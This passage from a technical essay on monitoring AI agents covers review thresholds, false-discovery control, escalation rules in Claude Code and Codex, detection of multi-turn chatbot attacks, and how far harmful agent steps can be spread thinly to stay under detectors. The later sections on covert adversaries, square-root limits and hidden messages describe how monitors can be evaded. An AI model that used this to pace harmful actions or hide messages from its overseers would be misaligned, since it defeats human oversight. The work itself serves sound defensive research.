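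The operator can also wait one more step before deciding. Suppose a bad agent does its $40,000 of damage evenly over 200 steps, and *p* has just reached 0.05%. Reviewing now gains nothing on average, since the expected saving equals the $20 cost. If the operator waits one step and reviews only if the monitor flags it, there is a 2% chance of a flag, which would raise *p* to about 0.25% and make the review worth $79 more than it costs. Waiting is therefore worth about $1.60. But if the next step could do all the damage, waiting is worth nothing, because a review after that step would come too late to prevent it.

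So *L* should depend on the action the agent is about to take. Partnership on AI classes sending a message as irreversible and working in a sandbox as reversible. An operator might let mild suspicion build up while an agent edits files in a sandbox, but order a review at the same level of suspicion before the agent sends an email.

Some versions of the waiting problem have exact solutions. Shiryaev's threshold on the probability of a change is also the best rule when each false alarm carries a fixed penalty and each step of delay adds another fixed penalty. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe a result by Vincent Poor for damage that compounds. If the penalty for delay grows by a factor of β with each step, the best rule is a CUSUM with log β added to every step's evidence. With growth of 5% per step, the example monitor's evidence falls by an average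 of 0.0025 per benign step instead of 0.0513. The total then stays nearer to an alarm, so the threshold must be higher to keep false alarms equally rare.

### When nearly every alarm is false

If an operator runs 100,000 trajectories a day and 10 of them are bad, a test with a 1% false alarm rate and 80% power will raise an average of about 1,000 false alarms and 8 true ones a day, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real.

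Such a monitor can still be worth running, because its alarms justify a closer look even though they don't justify a halt. The chance that an alarm is real is 0.8%, which is above the 0.05% needed to justify a review but below the 1.25% needed to justify a halt. Reviewing all 1,008 alarms costs about $20,000 a day and could prevent up to $320,000 of damage. Halting all 1,008 trajectories would cost $504,000.

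This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises a bad trajectory on sight. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and about 5% after a long run of prompts. Reviewing the day's alarms would prevent about $44,000 of damage at 13.6% and still pay for itself, but at 5% it would prevent only $16,000 and lose money. The form of the question may also matter, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run a single action but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval.

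The other remedy is to lower the false alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real, it would have to fall to about 0.008% with no loss of power. Certifying that rate from past maxima with 95% confidence would take more than 37,000 benign trajectories.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports figures for a monitor that OpenAI runs on its own coding agents. Over five months and tens of millions of trajectories, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. This works out to roughly seven moderate alerts a day, and at most about one per 10,000 trajectories. Many of these alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. OpenAI says the monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging but doesn't show how much misbehaviour both the monitor and employees missed. The monitor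 checks trajectories after the fact, so an alert can lead to an investigation but comes too late to stop the action.

### Limiting the share of false alarms

An operator with a fixed number of reviewers may care less about the false alarm rate than about the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show how to control it across many detectors running in parallel. With *K* trajectories, each with its own e-process, and a limit α on the false discovery rate, the operator proceeds as follows:

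1. Sort the *K* evidence values from highest to lowest.
2. Find the largest *r* for which the *r*th highest value is at least *K*/(α*r*).
3. Raise an alarm on those *r* trajectories, or on none if no *r* qualifies.

With 100 trajectories and a 10% limit, the required values are 1,000 for one alarm, 500 each for two, 333 each for three and 250 each for four. If the highest values are 2,000, 600, 340 and 240, the first three trajectories raise alarms, although the third would not have qualified on its own.

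The proof adds up each false alarm's contribution to the false share. If the rule raises *r* alarms, each false one contributes 1/*r*. The evidence behind it is at least *K*/(α*r*), so 1/*r* is at most α/*K* times that evidence. The false share is therefore at most α/*K* times the total evidence against all the benign trajectories. There are at most *K* of these, each with expected evidence of at most one, so the expected false share is at most α. The trajectories don't have to be independent, but each e-process must remain valid when the operator decides when to stop by looking at all the trajectories together.

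The threshold also equals 1 divided by the product of α and the fraction of trajectories that raise alarms. That fraction stands in for the base rate, so the operator doesn't have to specify one. When bad trajectories are rare, the rule requires a great deal of evidence. With 100,000 trajectories, eight alarms and a 50% limit, each alarm needs a likelihood ratio of 25,000. The example monitor takes about 120 bad steps to reach that ratio, compared with about 55 for the ordinary threshold of 100. The cost rule would call for a review at a ratio of 5. A limit on false discoveries rules out many worthwhile reviews, so it makes most sense when reviewers are already at capacity or an alarm has serious consequences, such as suspending a customer's account.

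The rule doesn't give the same guarantee with CUSUMs. Even if no agent is ever bad, a bank of CUSUMs will eventually raise an alarm, and an operator who acts on the first one will have a false discovery rate of 100%. Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that raising the average run length does not change this. They instead limit the error per step of expected monitoring. An operator who wants a false discovery rate of 5% over at most 400 steps sets α to 0.05/400, so with 100 detectors the evidence must reach 800,000/*r*. This is nearly the same as dividing each gambler's stake equally among 400 starting points. In simulations with those settings, where scores in some streams rose by half a standard deviation, the method found more of the changed streams and found them sooner than a CUSUM procedure adjusted for the same 400 steps.

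*Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (2013) also limits the expected share of cleared streams that are bad. This limit is of little use when bad trajectories are so rare. If the operator cleared all 100,000 trajectories without looking, only 0.01% of them would be bad.

### Adding a review to the total

A reviewer's verdict is one more observation, with its own likelihood ratio. The ratio has to take into account what triggered the review, because the reviewer is looking at the same suspicious steps that the monitor flagged. The two-stage check that Anthropic built for Claude Code shows how this works, since the second stage reviews only what the first one flags. The published error rates imply these shares:

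| Outcome | Dangerous actions | Benign actions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage allows it | 6.6% | 91.5% | 0.07 |
| First stage flags it, second allows it | 10.4% | 8.1% | 1.3 |
| Both stages flag it | 83.0% | 0.4% | 208 |

The first flag adds 2.40 to the total, and the second stage's clearance then subtracts about 2.15. Clearance therefore roughly cancels the flag but gives no evidence that the action was safe. An action that the first stage allowed is far less likely to be dangerous than one that the second stage had to rescue. (The figures for dangerous actions come from only 52 cases, so the 1.3 could really be somewhat below 1.)

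If the operator adds the verdict this way, the false alarm guarantee still holds, because the verdict is another fair bet. Many operators would prefer to reset the total to zero after a clean review, because a person has looked at everything so far. Whether this is safe depends on what the total was before the reset.

Resetting a total that is above zero discards evidence against the agent, like a gambler throwing away part of her winnings, so Ville's inequality still holds. After a false alarm at a threshold of 100, a second one requires the fresh stake to grow a hundredfold again, so at most one benign trajectory in 10,000 has two false alarms. This bound assumes that the benign distribution is correct. If a legitimate but unusual task keeps triggering the monitor, each reset only leads to the same alarm, and the operator needs a better description of benign behaviour.

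If the total was below zero, resetting it gives the gambler new money. A reset is useful because a long quiet stretch would otherwise hide later misbehaviour. But each new stake has up to a 1% chance of growing a hundredfold, whatever happened to the earlier ones. An operator who resets after a clean check every ten steps runs 20 tests over 200 steps, which raises the bound on the chance of a false alarm from 1% to 20%.

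The operator can keep the 1% limit by dividing it among the tests, for instance 0.5% for the first, 0.25% for the second, and so on. The threshold then starts at 200 and doubles with each reset. Each doubling adds 0.69 to the threshold's natural logarithm, so with the example monitor it takes about eight more bad steps to reach. Alternatively, the operator can run a CUSUM and let a clean verdict lower the total to zero but not below. This prevents an agent from passing an early review to offset later bad steps, though the guarantee is then on average run length.

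### A middle zone that triggers a deeper check

*SafeDream*, which uses a CUSUM to detect multi-turn attacks on a chatbot, has two levels of evidence. Just before each reply, the monitor reads the internal activity of the chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B, and reduces it to 69 numbers, five of which measure directions associated with refusing harmful requests. A small network converts them all into a risk score between 0 and 1. The CUSUM accumulates the score's log-odds minus their average in benign conversations, and has an alarm threshold *A*.

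The paper calls the range between a fixed fraction of *A* and *A* itself the gray zone. When the total enters this range, a second small network simulates how the conversation might continue. It generates eight futures of three turns each with user messages drawn from past attacks, and eight more with messages drawn from benign conversations. The CUSUM continues through each future. If the average final total is much higher in the attack futures than in the benign ones, the monitor raises an alarm immediately. Otherwise it waits for the next real turn. The simulation adds less than a tenth of a second.

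The experiments measured how many turns before compliance the alarm came, with compliance defined as the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers judged harmful. Results on XGuard-Train, a collection of about 30,000 attack conversations averaging five turns, show what each part contributes:

| Version | Attacks caught | False alarm rate | Turns before compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
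| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| No simulated futures | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |
| No CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Attack futures only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 |

On two other benchmarks, the full system raised its alarm 1.20 and 1.06 turns before compliance, with false alarm rates of 6.6% and 8.0%. The best competing method, which retrains the chatbot, raised its alarm only 0.38 turns before compliance on XGuard-Train, with a slightly lower false alarm rate of 5.9%.

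The comparison with benign futures is important because many harmless conversations look dangerous when the only futures considered are attacks. The second row is harder to interpret because the deeper check can only add alarms, so removing it at fixed settings could not raise the false alarm rate from 7.9% to 10.2%. Something else probably changed too, such as the thresholds or the risk network, whose training normally includes simulated futures.

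The simulated futures measure how easily typical attack messages would get the chatbot to comply from its present state. This is useful to know before the next reply, but the simulations also contain no new evidence about the user, and an innocent user can bring a chatbot to a vulnerable point too.

The lead also depends on how compliance is defined. If one of the three classifiers is enough to count as compliance, the alarm comes an average of 1.53 turns *after* compliance. All the experiments used one chatbot, and the method needs access to the chatbot's internal activity.

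The CUSUM would need to change for a long-running agent. It subtracts only the benign average, with no drift allowance, so the total doesn't tend to fall in benign conversations. This does little harm over five turns but would cause constant false alarms over several hundred steps.

### Handing over to a stronger model

Escalation can also mean passing a task from a weak model to a strong one, as in the reruns by Kumar and colleagues. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when a "junior" model should hand over the task partway through its answer. After each token, the method uses the junior model's uncertainty to update *b*, the probability that the model's finished answer will be correct. The log-odds of *b* are the prior log-odds plus Wald's running total.

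Let a wrong answer cost *L*, a handover γ, and each further junior step κ, and let the "senior" model be right with probability *q*. Handing over costs γ + (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and finishing the answer with *m* steps left costs *m*κ + (1 − *b*)*L*. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

*b* < *q* − γ/*L* + *m*κ/*L*.

With no steps left, this means the chance of failure must exceed the simple cost rule's threshold, γ/*L*, plus the senior model's own failure rate.

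This formula compares handing over now with never handing over. To include the option of deciding later, Shaikh works backwards from the last step, finding at each value of *b* whether one more observation is worth making. The best policy is a threshold on *b* that changes from step to step.

In a simulation with 40-step answers, the junior model was right 60% of the time and the senior 90%. An error cost 1, a handover 0.15 and a junior step 0.002. The rules performed very differently:

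| Rule | Correct answers | Computing cost | Handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the senior model | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
| Simple formula | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
| Best constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.111 | not given |
| Backward calculation | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

The simple formula handed over 62% of questions at the first token, because its opening threshold of 0.828 was above the 60% prior. The backward calculation waited until *b* fell below 0.02 early on, or 0.08 later, and used 0.75 only at the last step. One more observation cost so little that deciding early made sense only when the answer was nearly certain to be wrong. (Both models together beat the senior one only because the simulation made the senior model equally reliable on easy and hard questions, as Shaikh points out.)

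An operator watching for harm can't be this patient. A half-written answer does no damage, so each extra step uses only computing time. But an agent's next step may be harmful, and early thresholds as strict as 2% would leave the agent running.

Shaikh's warning about calibration also applies here. At the simple formula's threshold, errors in *b* raise the expected cost by at most *L* times the average size of the error. For the agent with a preventable loss of $40,000, an average error of 0.05 percentage points can add up to $20, the price of a review. In the simulation, Shaikh gave 30% of the failing answers the signals of successful ones. The junior model's handover rate fell from 47% to 37% when more handovers were needed, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%.

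A first test with real models used 257 short programming tasks, with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B as the junior model and the 7B version as the senior. On its own, the junior model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the senior solved 80.9%. A fixed threshold of *b* = 0.5 sent 37% of tasks to the senior model, on average 29% of the way through the junior model's answer, and raised accuracy to 74.7%. The two models together wrote 2% fewer tokens than the junior model alone, because stopping its answers early saved slightly more tokens than the senior model used. Letting the junior model finish before deciding whether to hand over took 41% more tokens than the junior model alone and gave about the same accuracy as handing over early.

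Those totals count tokens from both models equally, although a token from the larger model takes more compute to produce. The test also left out the backward calculation, so the benefit of waiting remains unproven on real models. Near the start of an answer, *b* was barely better than chance at predicting success, so early decisions had weak support. Its AUROC reached 0.76 only at the end. Of the smaller model's 97 failures, 43 were on tasks that the larger model also failed, so no handover rule could have prevented them.

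### Escalation rules in coding agents

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a rule much like Claude Code's, which is three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Codex also has a second model check risky actions and lets the agent try another approach after a refusal.

When a Claude Code session reaches either limit, ordinary permission prompts return. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can't change the limits, and approving the prompted action restores automatic checking. The session total resets to zero only when it reaches 20 and triggers the prompts. In Codex, the agent's current turn ends after three refusals in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that anything other than a refusal resets the count of consecutive refusals.

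In both, a refusal stops one action, and only a pattern of refusals brings a wider interruption. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reduction in interruptions with a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed a review, and each would have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewing model refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

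For comparison, an operator could build a CUSUM from the Claude Code checker's block rates of 0.4% for benign actions and 83% for dangerous ones. If one checked action in ten from a bad agent is dangerous, the checker blocks about 8.7% of that agent's actions. Each block then adds 3.08 to the total and each allowed action subtracts 0.087. With a threshold of 9.21, three blocks in a row raise an alarm, as in the product. Four blocks with up to 35 allowed actions among them also raise an alarm, as do five with up to 71.

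The rules differ in how they treat allowed actions. In Claude Code, one allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but no number of them lowers the session total. In the CUSUM, each allowed action removes a small amount of suspicion. For the bad agent just described, the CUSUM would raise an alarm after about 50 checked actions, with fewer than one dangerous action getting through on average. Claude Code's rule would take a little over 200, with three or four getting through. The CUSUM also has a longer average run length, at least 10,000 benign actions before a false alarm, against about 5,000 for Claude Code's rule. The window in Codex is slower to react to such an agent. At OpenAI's reported rates of 90.3% of overeager actions refused and 99.1% of acceptable ones approved, the window would typically contain about five refusals, half the limit.

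These figures assume that blocks are independent, but real ones often aren't. At a block rate of 0.4%, independent errors would produce three blocks in a row only about once in 16 million benign actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the checker lacks information about the user's infrastructure, so it keeps refusing the same harmless action. The CUSUM would raise a false alarm in that case too. Prompting the user is a sensible response because the user can supply the missing information.

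A non-interactive run may have no user to prompt. Claude Code originally ended the process in that case. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now blocks the action and lets the agent keep working, so the count no longer triggers any escalation in these runs.

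## How much harm can be spread too thinly to detect

The misbehaving agent in those comparisons took one dangerous action in ten. An attacker who controls an agent can lower that rate by mixing a few harmful steps into a long stretch of legitimate work. As the rate falls, the evidence shrinks faster than the harm does, so there is always some amount of harm that no detector can reliably catch, and a defender can calculate that amount.

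### Why thin attacks leave so little evidence

Suppose a fraction ε of an agent's steps are harmful, at random positions. Let *r* be how many times as probable an observation is on a harmful step as on a benign one. The defender doesn't know which steps are harmful, so the likelihood ratio for one step is not *r* but

1 + ε(*r* − 1).

If a monitor flags 2% of benign steps and 50% of harmful ones, a flag is 25 times as probable on a harmful step. But if only 2.8% of an attacking agent's steps are harmful, a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.67, because most of the agent's flags still come from benign steps.

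Thinning the attack therefore weakens the evidence twice. Halving ε halves the number of extra flags, and it also roughly halves the weight of each one. For small ε, the average evidence per step (the KL divergence) is about

½*V*ε²,

where *V* is the average of (*r* − 1)² over benign observations. *V* measures how visible one harmful step is. For a monitor that flags a fraction *h* of harmful steps and *q* of benign ones, it equals (*h* − *q*)²/(*q*(1 − *q*)), or 11.8 in this example.

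If *k* of *n* steps are harmful, then ε = *k*/*n* and the whole trajectory yields about *Vk*²/(2*n*) units of evidence. Setting this equal to *E*, the amount an alarm requires, and solving for *k* gives

*k* = √(2*En*/*V*).

The number of harmful steps that fit below the limit grows with the square root of the trajectory's length.

### Twenty-eight steps in a thousand

A one-sided test with a 1% false alarm rate needs 4.6 units of evidence. With the example monitor, the formula gives these limits:

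| Steps | Harmful steps | Share harmful | Flags expected if benign | Standard deviation | Extra flags from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28 | 2.8% | 20 | 4.4 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 88 | 0.88% | 200 | 14 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 280 | 0.28% | 2,000 | 44 | 134 |
| 1,000,000 | 885 | 0.09% | 20,000 | 140 | 425 |

In every row the attack adds about three standard deviations' worth of flags. Chance variation in the number of benign flags grows with the square root of the length, and the attack can grow at the same pace without standing out any more. (The formula is approximate. The exact KL divergence gives 31 harmful steps in 1,000 and 283 in 100,000.)

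An attacker at this limit can still be detected. With 28 harmful steps in 1,000, a sequential test built for this attack raises an alarm about half the time. Counting the flags once at the end, with an alarm at 32 or more, catches nearly two thirds of such trajectories and has a false alarm rate just under 1%. A defender who has to guess the attack does worse, because this attacker's flag rate of 3.3% is below the break-even level of a test built for 10%.

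The harm escapes detection only because it is spread thinly. If the defender knew which steps to examine, each harmful one would yield 1.27 units on average, and four would be enough to raise an alarm.

A better monitor lowers the limit, but only by the square root of the improvement in *V*. Over 100,000 steps, raising the share of harmful steps flagged from 50% to 90% reduces the number that can go undetected from 280 to about 150. Cutting the benign flag rate from 2% to 0.4% instead reduces it to about 120. The limit also depends on how much of the record the defender combines in one test. Across a hundred trajectories of 1,000 steps, 2,800 harmful steps can go undetected if each trajectory has its own test, but only 280 if one test covers them all.

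These figures apply only if the defender knows the benign flag rate exactly. In the 100,000-step row, the attack raises the rate from 2% to 2.13%. If the operator knows only that benign tasks have rates between 2% and 2.2%, an attacker on a 2% task can make one step in 240 harmful and stay within the benign range indefinitely. The number of undetected harmful steps then grows in proportion to the task's length, and beyond about 45,000 steps it exceeds the square-root limit. Correlation between steps also helps the attacker: a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring steps roughly triples the variance, so about 1.7 times as many harmful steps can go undetected.

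### The same law in covert communication

Radio engineers studied this problem when they asked how much a sender can transmit without anyone noticing the transmission. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) considered a sender, Alice, whose signal reaches both her receiver, Bob, and a warden, Willie, through random noise. They proved that Alice can send Bob a number of bits proportional to √*n* in *n* uses of the channel while keeping Willie's test for a transmission close to useless.

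The proof follows the same steps as the calculation for agents. If the noise has variance σ² and Alice's signal has average power *P*, the KL divergence per use is about *P*²/(4σ⁴), which is again quadratic. Pinsker's inequality then implies that no test's detection probability can exceed its false alarm rate by more than √(*D*/2), where *D* is the expected evidence over all *n* uses. Alice keeps *D* fixed by lowering her power in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the total power she transmits grows with √*n*.

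For the example agent monitor, this standard of hiding is much stricter than the one based on 4.6 units. To keep the defender's advantage to ten percentage points, *D* must be at most 0.02. The agent can then take about two harmful steps in 1,000, or about 20 in 100,000.

Bash and colleagues also proved that if Alice tries to send more than the order of √*n* bits, either Willie detects her almost surely as *n* grows or Bob cannot read the message reliably. Willie can detect her without understanding her code by averaging the squares of his readings. This average settles to within about 1/√*n* of the noise level, so any stronger signal eventually stands out. The hidden message can grow without limit, but the number of bits per use of the channel falls towards zero.

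Alice and Bob need a shared secret for this, generally a codebook that Willie has not seen. If he had it, he could decode the message as Bob does. Similarly, the agent calculation requires the harmful steps to be at positions the defender cannot predict.

Steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary files, also has a square-root law, and this one fits agents more closely. A sender can safely alter about √*n* of the *n* symbols in a file. Later work extended this result to files whose symbols depend on their neighbours, which suggests that the law does not hold only for independent symbols.

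Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, extended the radio result to channels with a finite set of symbols and calculated the exact constants. Their theorem excludes channels on which some mixture of transmitted symbols looks exactly like silence. The equivalent for agents is a monitor that gives some kind of harmful step the same scores as benign ones. *V* is then zero for that kind, and the formula sets no limit on how many such steps the agent can take. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) describes another exception, in which the sender hides the message in the timing of items passing through a queue. If the secret key is long enough, the hidden information can then grow in proportion to *n*.

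### An adversary who knows the false alarm target

A CUSUM on a continuously running agent has no fixed *n*, so its natural timescale is the average run length γ. In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) studied an attacker who knows γ and chooses the strength of the attack accordingly.

They modelled the scores as a Brownian motion, the continuous version of adding up bell-curve scores with a standard deviation of 1. The attack adds a constant shift μ. For this model, the run length and the worst-case average delay of a CUSUM with threshold *h* have exact formulas:

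γ = (2/μ²)(e^*h* − *h* − 1)

delay = (2/μ²)(e^(−*h*) + *h* − 1).

Ramtin and colleagues defined damage as the shift multiplied by the delay. With γ set to 10,000 steps, the formulas give:

| Shift per step | Average delay | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.033 | 2,330 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 5,640 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 9,370 | 9 |

An attack does the most damage at an intermediate strength, when the shift it causes is proportional to 1/√γ. A much stronger attack sets off the alarm quickly, and a much weaker one achieves almost nothing per step. The maximum damage is about 0.77√γ, so making false alarms a hundred times rarer allows ten times as much damage.

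At the bottom of the table, the delay is nearly as long as the wait for a false alarm, so an alarm is almost no evidence that an attack is under way. Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert when the delay grows in proportion to γ. Lorden's classical law, under which the delay grows only with log γ, assumes that the attack stays the same as γ increases, so it doesn't cover an attacker who acts more gently when the false alarm target is stricter.

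By a rough conversion to the example monitor, an attacker who makes every step harmful completes about 7 harmful steps before the alarm when γ is 10,000, and about 11 when γ is a million. The most damaging patient attacker completes about 22 when γ is 10,000 and about 224 when γ is a million, but those 224 harmful steps are spread over more than 230,000 steps in all.

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, proved matching results for scores that arrive one step at a time, which is closer to how agents work. In this setting the total can jump past the threshold, and this overshoot rules out exact formulas for the delay. They showed that the average overshoot vanishes as the attack becomes fainter, for both normally and exponentially distributed scores. How the delay grows depends on γ*D*, where *D* is the KL divergence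 between benign and attacked scores. The delay is about log(γ*D*)/*D* if γ*D* grows without limit, and proportional to γ if γ*D* stays bounded.

The square-root growth in damage depends on how harm relates to the shift. If harm per step is proportional to *D*^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, the largest total damage grows as γ^(1 − ρ). The KL divergence *D* is roughly proportional to the square of the shift, so harm proportional to the shift means ρ = ½ and damage of order √γ. If halving the shift loses less than half the harm, ρ is below ½ and damage grows faster than √γ. If harm is proportional to *D* itself, damage is only of order log γ and the attacker gains nothing by spreading it out.

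Both papers assume that the attacker knows γ and applies the same attack at every step once it starts. The 2026 analysis also assumes that observations are independent, which the Brownian model implies too. In both papers, the CUSUM uses the attack's true distribution, however faint the attack is. This favours the defender, since a real operator would have to guess the distribution. An attacker who can vary the attack over time also has more options. Against a well-informed attacker, the worst damage in practice could therefore exceed 0.77√γ.

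### Worst-case harm in industrial control

Engineers who protect chemical plants and power networks often compare detectors by the most harm an attacker can do without ever raising an alarm. This measure needs no assumption about how the attacker behaves. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) applies it to an attacker who replaces a plant's sensor readings. A model of the plant predicts each reading, and the detector uses the squared, standardised prediction error, *z*.

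A single-measurement detector raises an alarm when *z* exceeds a threshold *a*, so an attacker who knows the system can hold *z* at *a* forever. The CUSUM instead accumulates *z* − *b*, where *b* is its drift allowance. The attacker can raise this sum to the CUSUM's alarm threshold in one large push, but must then keep *z* at or below *b*. The effect of the push fades in a stable plant, so the lasting error in the plant's estimated state depends only on *b*. The error grows with the square root of *z*, so the single-measurement detector allows √(*a*/*b*) times as much lasting error as the CUSUM.

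In a simulated chemical reactor with a false alarm on 2% of measurements, the ratio was 1.28. A smaller drift allowance would have made the ratio larger. The formula gives ratios of 1.5 to 2.1 for two sensors and false alarm rates from 10% down to 1%, with *b* as low as possible. Murguia and Ruths say "at least two times", which fits *a*/*b* without the square root. If the plant is unstable, the error can grow without limit under either detector.

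Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, added a detector that sums *z* over the most recent measurements. Their settings for a reactor with three sensors, with false alarms on 5% of measurements, imply these limits:

| Detector | Highest *z* the attacker can sustain | Lasting deviation relative to CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Single measurement | 7.81 | 1.61 |
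| Sum of last 4 | 5.26 | 1.32 |
| Sum of last 50 | 3.59 | 1.09 |
| CUSUM | 3.00 | 1.00 |

A detector with a longer memory restricts the attacker more, but the benefit levels off. *z* averages 3 even in a plant with no attack, and none of these detectors can force a constant attack to keep *z* below that average.

The harm here continues for as long as the attack does, so the total grows in proportion to time rather than its square root. The square-root law limits every detector, but these attacks evade only particular ones. A benign *z* varies widely between measurements, so a test that examined the spread of the scores as well as their total could flag a *z* that stays at exactly 3 as very unusual.

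An operator who tolerates routine false alarms can also miss what Tunga and colleagues call "hidden" attacks, which raise alarms exactly as often as normal operation does. Earlier work by two of them found that such attacks can cause arbitrarily large deviations unless the operator adds other checks. A yes-or-no detector raises the same alarm whether its threshold is exceeded slightly or enormously, so an attacker can do all the harm at moments when an alarm would seem routine.

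### Adding up scores or looking for the highest

The monitor has so far given only yes-or-no flags, so the best test for a thin attack has been to count them. Numerical scores allow other tests. If harmful steps are rare but each scores high, the highest score may reveal an attack that barely changes the sum.

Consider a 1,000-step trajectory in which benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful steps raise the mean. For tests with a false alarm rate of at most 1%, the detection rates are about:

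| Attack | Sum of all scores | Highest score | Number of scores above the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps raised by 0.5 | 99% | 3% | 94% |
| 40 steps raised by 1.8 | 48% | 25% | 76% |
| 10 steps raised by 3 | 8% | 67% | 80% |
| 1 step raised by 6 | 2% | 96% | 96% |

Adding up the scores of all the steps works best when the harm is spread over many steps that each look only slightly suspicious. Taking the highest score works well when a single step is highly suspicious. Between these extremes, counting the scores above a well-chosen cutoff works better than either method, but the best cutoff depends on the attack, which the defender doesn't know.

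Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, solved this with a statistic that tries every cutoff. They took the name "higher criticism" from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist proud of finding 11 significant results among 250 tests at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. The statistic works as follows:

1. Convert each score to a p-value, the probability that a benign step would score at least as high.
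2. For each cutoff *t*, count the p-values at or below *t* and subtract *nt*, the number expected if all steps are benign.
3. Divide the difference by its standard deviation, √(*nt*(1 − *t*)).
4. Take the largest result over all cutoffs up to some limit, such as one half.

To describe when detection is possible, let the number of harmful steps be *n*^(1 − *s*), so that a larger *s* means a sparser attack, and let each harmful step raise the mean score by √(2*r* log *n*), with *r* now a measure of strength. When *r* is 1, the shift is about as large as the highest benign score. As *n* grows, a test that knows *s* and *r* can separate attacked trajectories from benign ones almost perfectly if

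- *r* > *s* − ½, for *s* between ½ and ¾
- *r* > (1 − √(1 − *s*))², for *s* between ¾ and 1.

Below this boundary, every test fails. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above it without knowing *s* or *r*. A test that uses only the highest score does as well only when *s* is at least ¾, which means about 32 or fewer harmful steps in a million. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, fails whenever *s* exceeds ½, which means fewer than about √*n* harmful steps.

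The first part of the boundary is the square-root law in another form. For a bell curve shifted by *m*, the visibility *V* is e^(*m*²) − 1, which is about *n*^(2*r*) for the shift used here. The evidence, *Vk*²/(2*n*), then grows with *n* exactly when *r* > *s* − ½. As steps get louder, the number an attacker can hide falls very quickly. The formula stops working for sparser attacks because *V* then depends mostly on scores so high that they are unlikely to occur even once in *n* steps.

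For fairly faint attacks (*r* below ¼), the most informative cutoff is twice the shift. Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores, 1,000 of them shifted by 2.04. About 23 benign scores exceed 4.07, and the attack adds about 21 more, an excess of over four standard deviations. The sum of all the scores rises by only two standard deviations.

These results describe very long records. In one case that is detectable in theory, Donoho and Jin calculated that the expected signal would still be below the approximate alarm level at ten billion observations. In shorter records, the smallest p-value can dominate the statistic by chance, so Donoho and Jin recommend ignoring p-values below 1/*n*. The theory also assumes independent scores and a single test at the end, so an operator who recomputes the statistic after every step would have to calibrate the alarm threshold on whole past trajectories.

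### When the limit does not bind

The square-root law describes harm that an attacker can divide into many small, faint steps, but some harm cannot be divided. If it requires an action that the monitor flags 99% of the time, and only one benign step in 100,000 draws the same flag, a single flag provides 11.5 units of evidence. The formula then allows 0.3 harmful steps in 1,000, so even one step exceeds the limit. The alarm may still come too late, because the flagged action may already have done the damage. The law also counts harmful steps rather than measuring losses. A limit of 28 steps offers little protection if one of them could leak a whole database and the monitor flags such steps only half the time.

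A deadline also helps the defender. An attacker facing the example monitor needs about 12,800 steps in total to keep the evidence from 100 harmful steps below 4.6 units. If the task ends after 1,000 steps, the same 100 harmful steps produce about 36 units, about eight times the alarm threshold. Limits on how long an agent can run have the same effect, unless the attacker can continue in a new trajectory with a fresh test.

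The attacker may also misjudge the monitor. An attacker who believes it flags 50% of harmful steps might plan 28 harmful steps in 1,000, expecting about 4 units of evidence. If the monitor actually flags 90%, those steps produce 11.5. A cautious attacker has to plan for the best monitor the defender might plausibly have, and so does less harm. Similarly, Bash and colleagues found that a sender who cannot put any lower bound on the noise in the warden's receiver has to keep the message's length growing more slowly than √*n*.

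Murguia and Ruths point out that an attacker who wants to use all the room below a CUSUM's threshold must know its current total, which depends on every score since the last reset. Their worst-case figures assume that the attacker has this number, although the plant never sends it over the network. Without it, the attacker must leave a margin or risk an alarm. This protection is limited because an attacker can keep a steady attack below the drift allowance without knowing the total.

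## Catching slow attacks on real agents

The limit of 28 harmful steps in 1,000 assumes that the defender knows exactly how often the monitor flags each kind of step. Experiments on actual attacks are much less precise, and few of them spread the attack over a long trajectory. Corll's *Amplify, Don't Create* reports the most direct experiment, which is also one of the smallest. It tested whether a CUSUM could catch planted instructions that each scored too low to set off an alarm.

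### What a running total added

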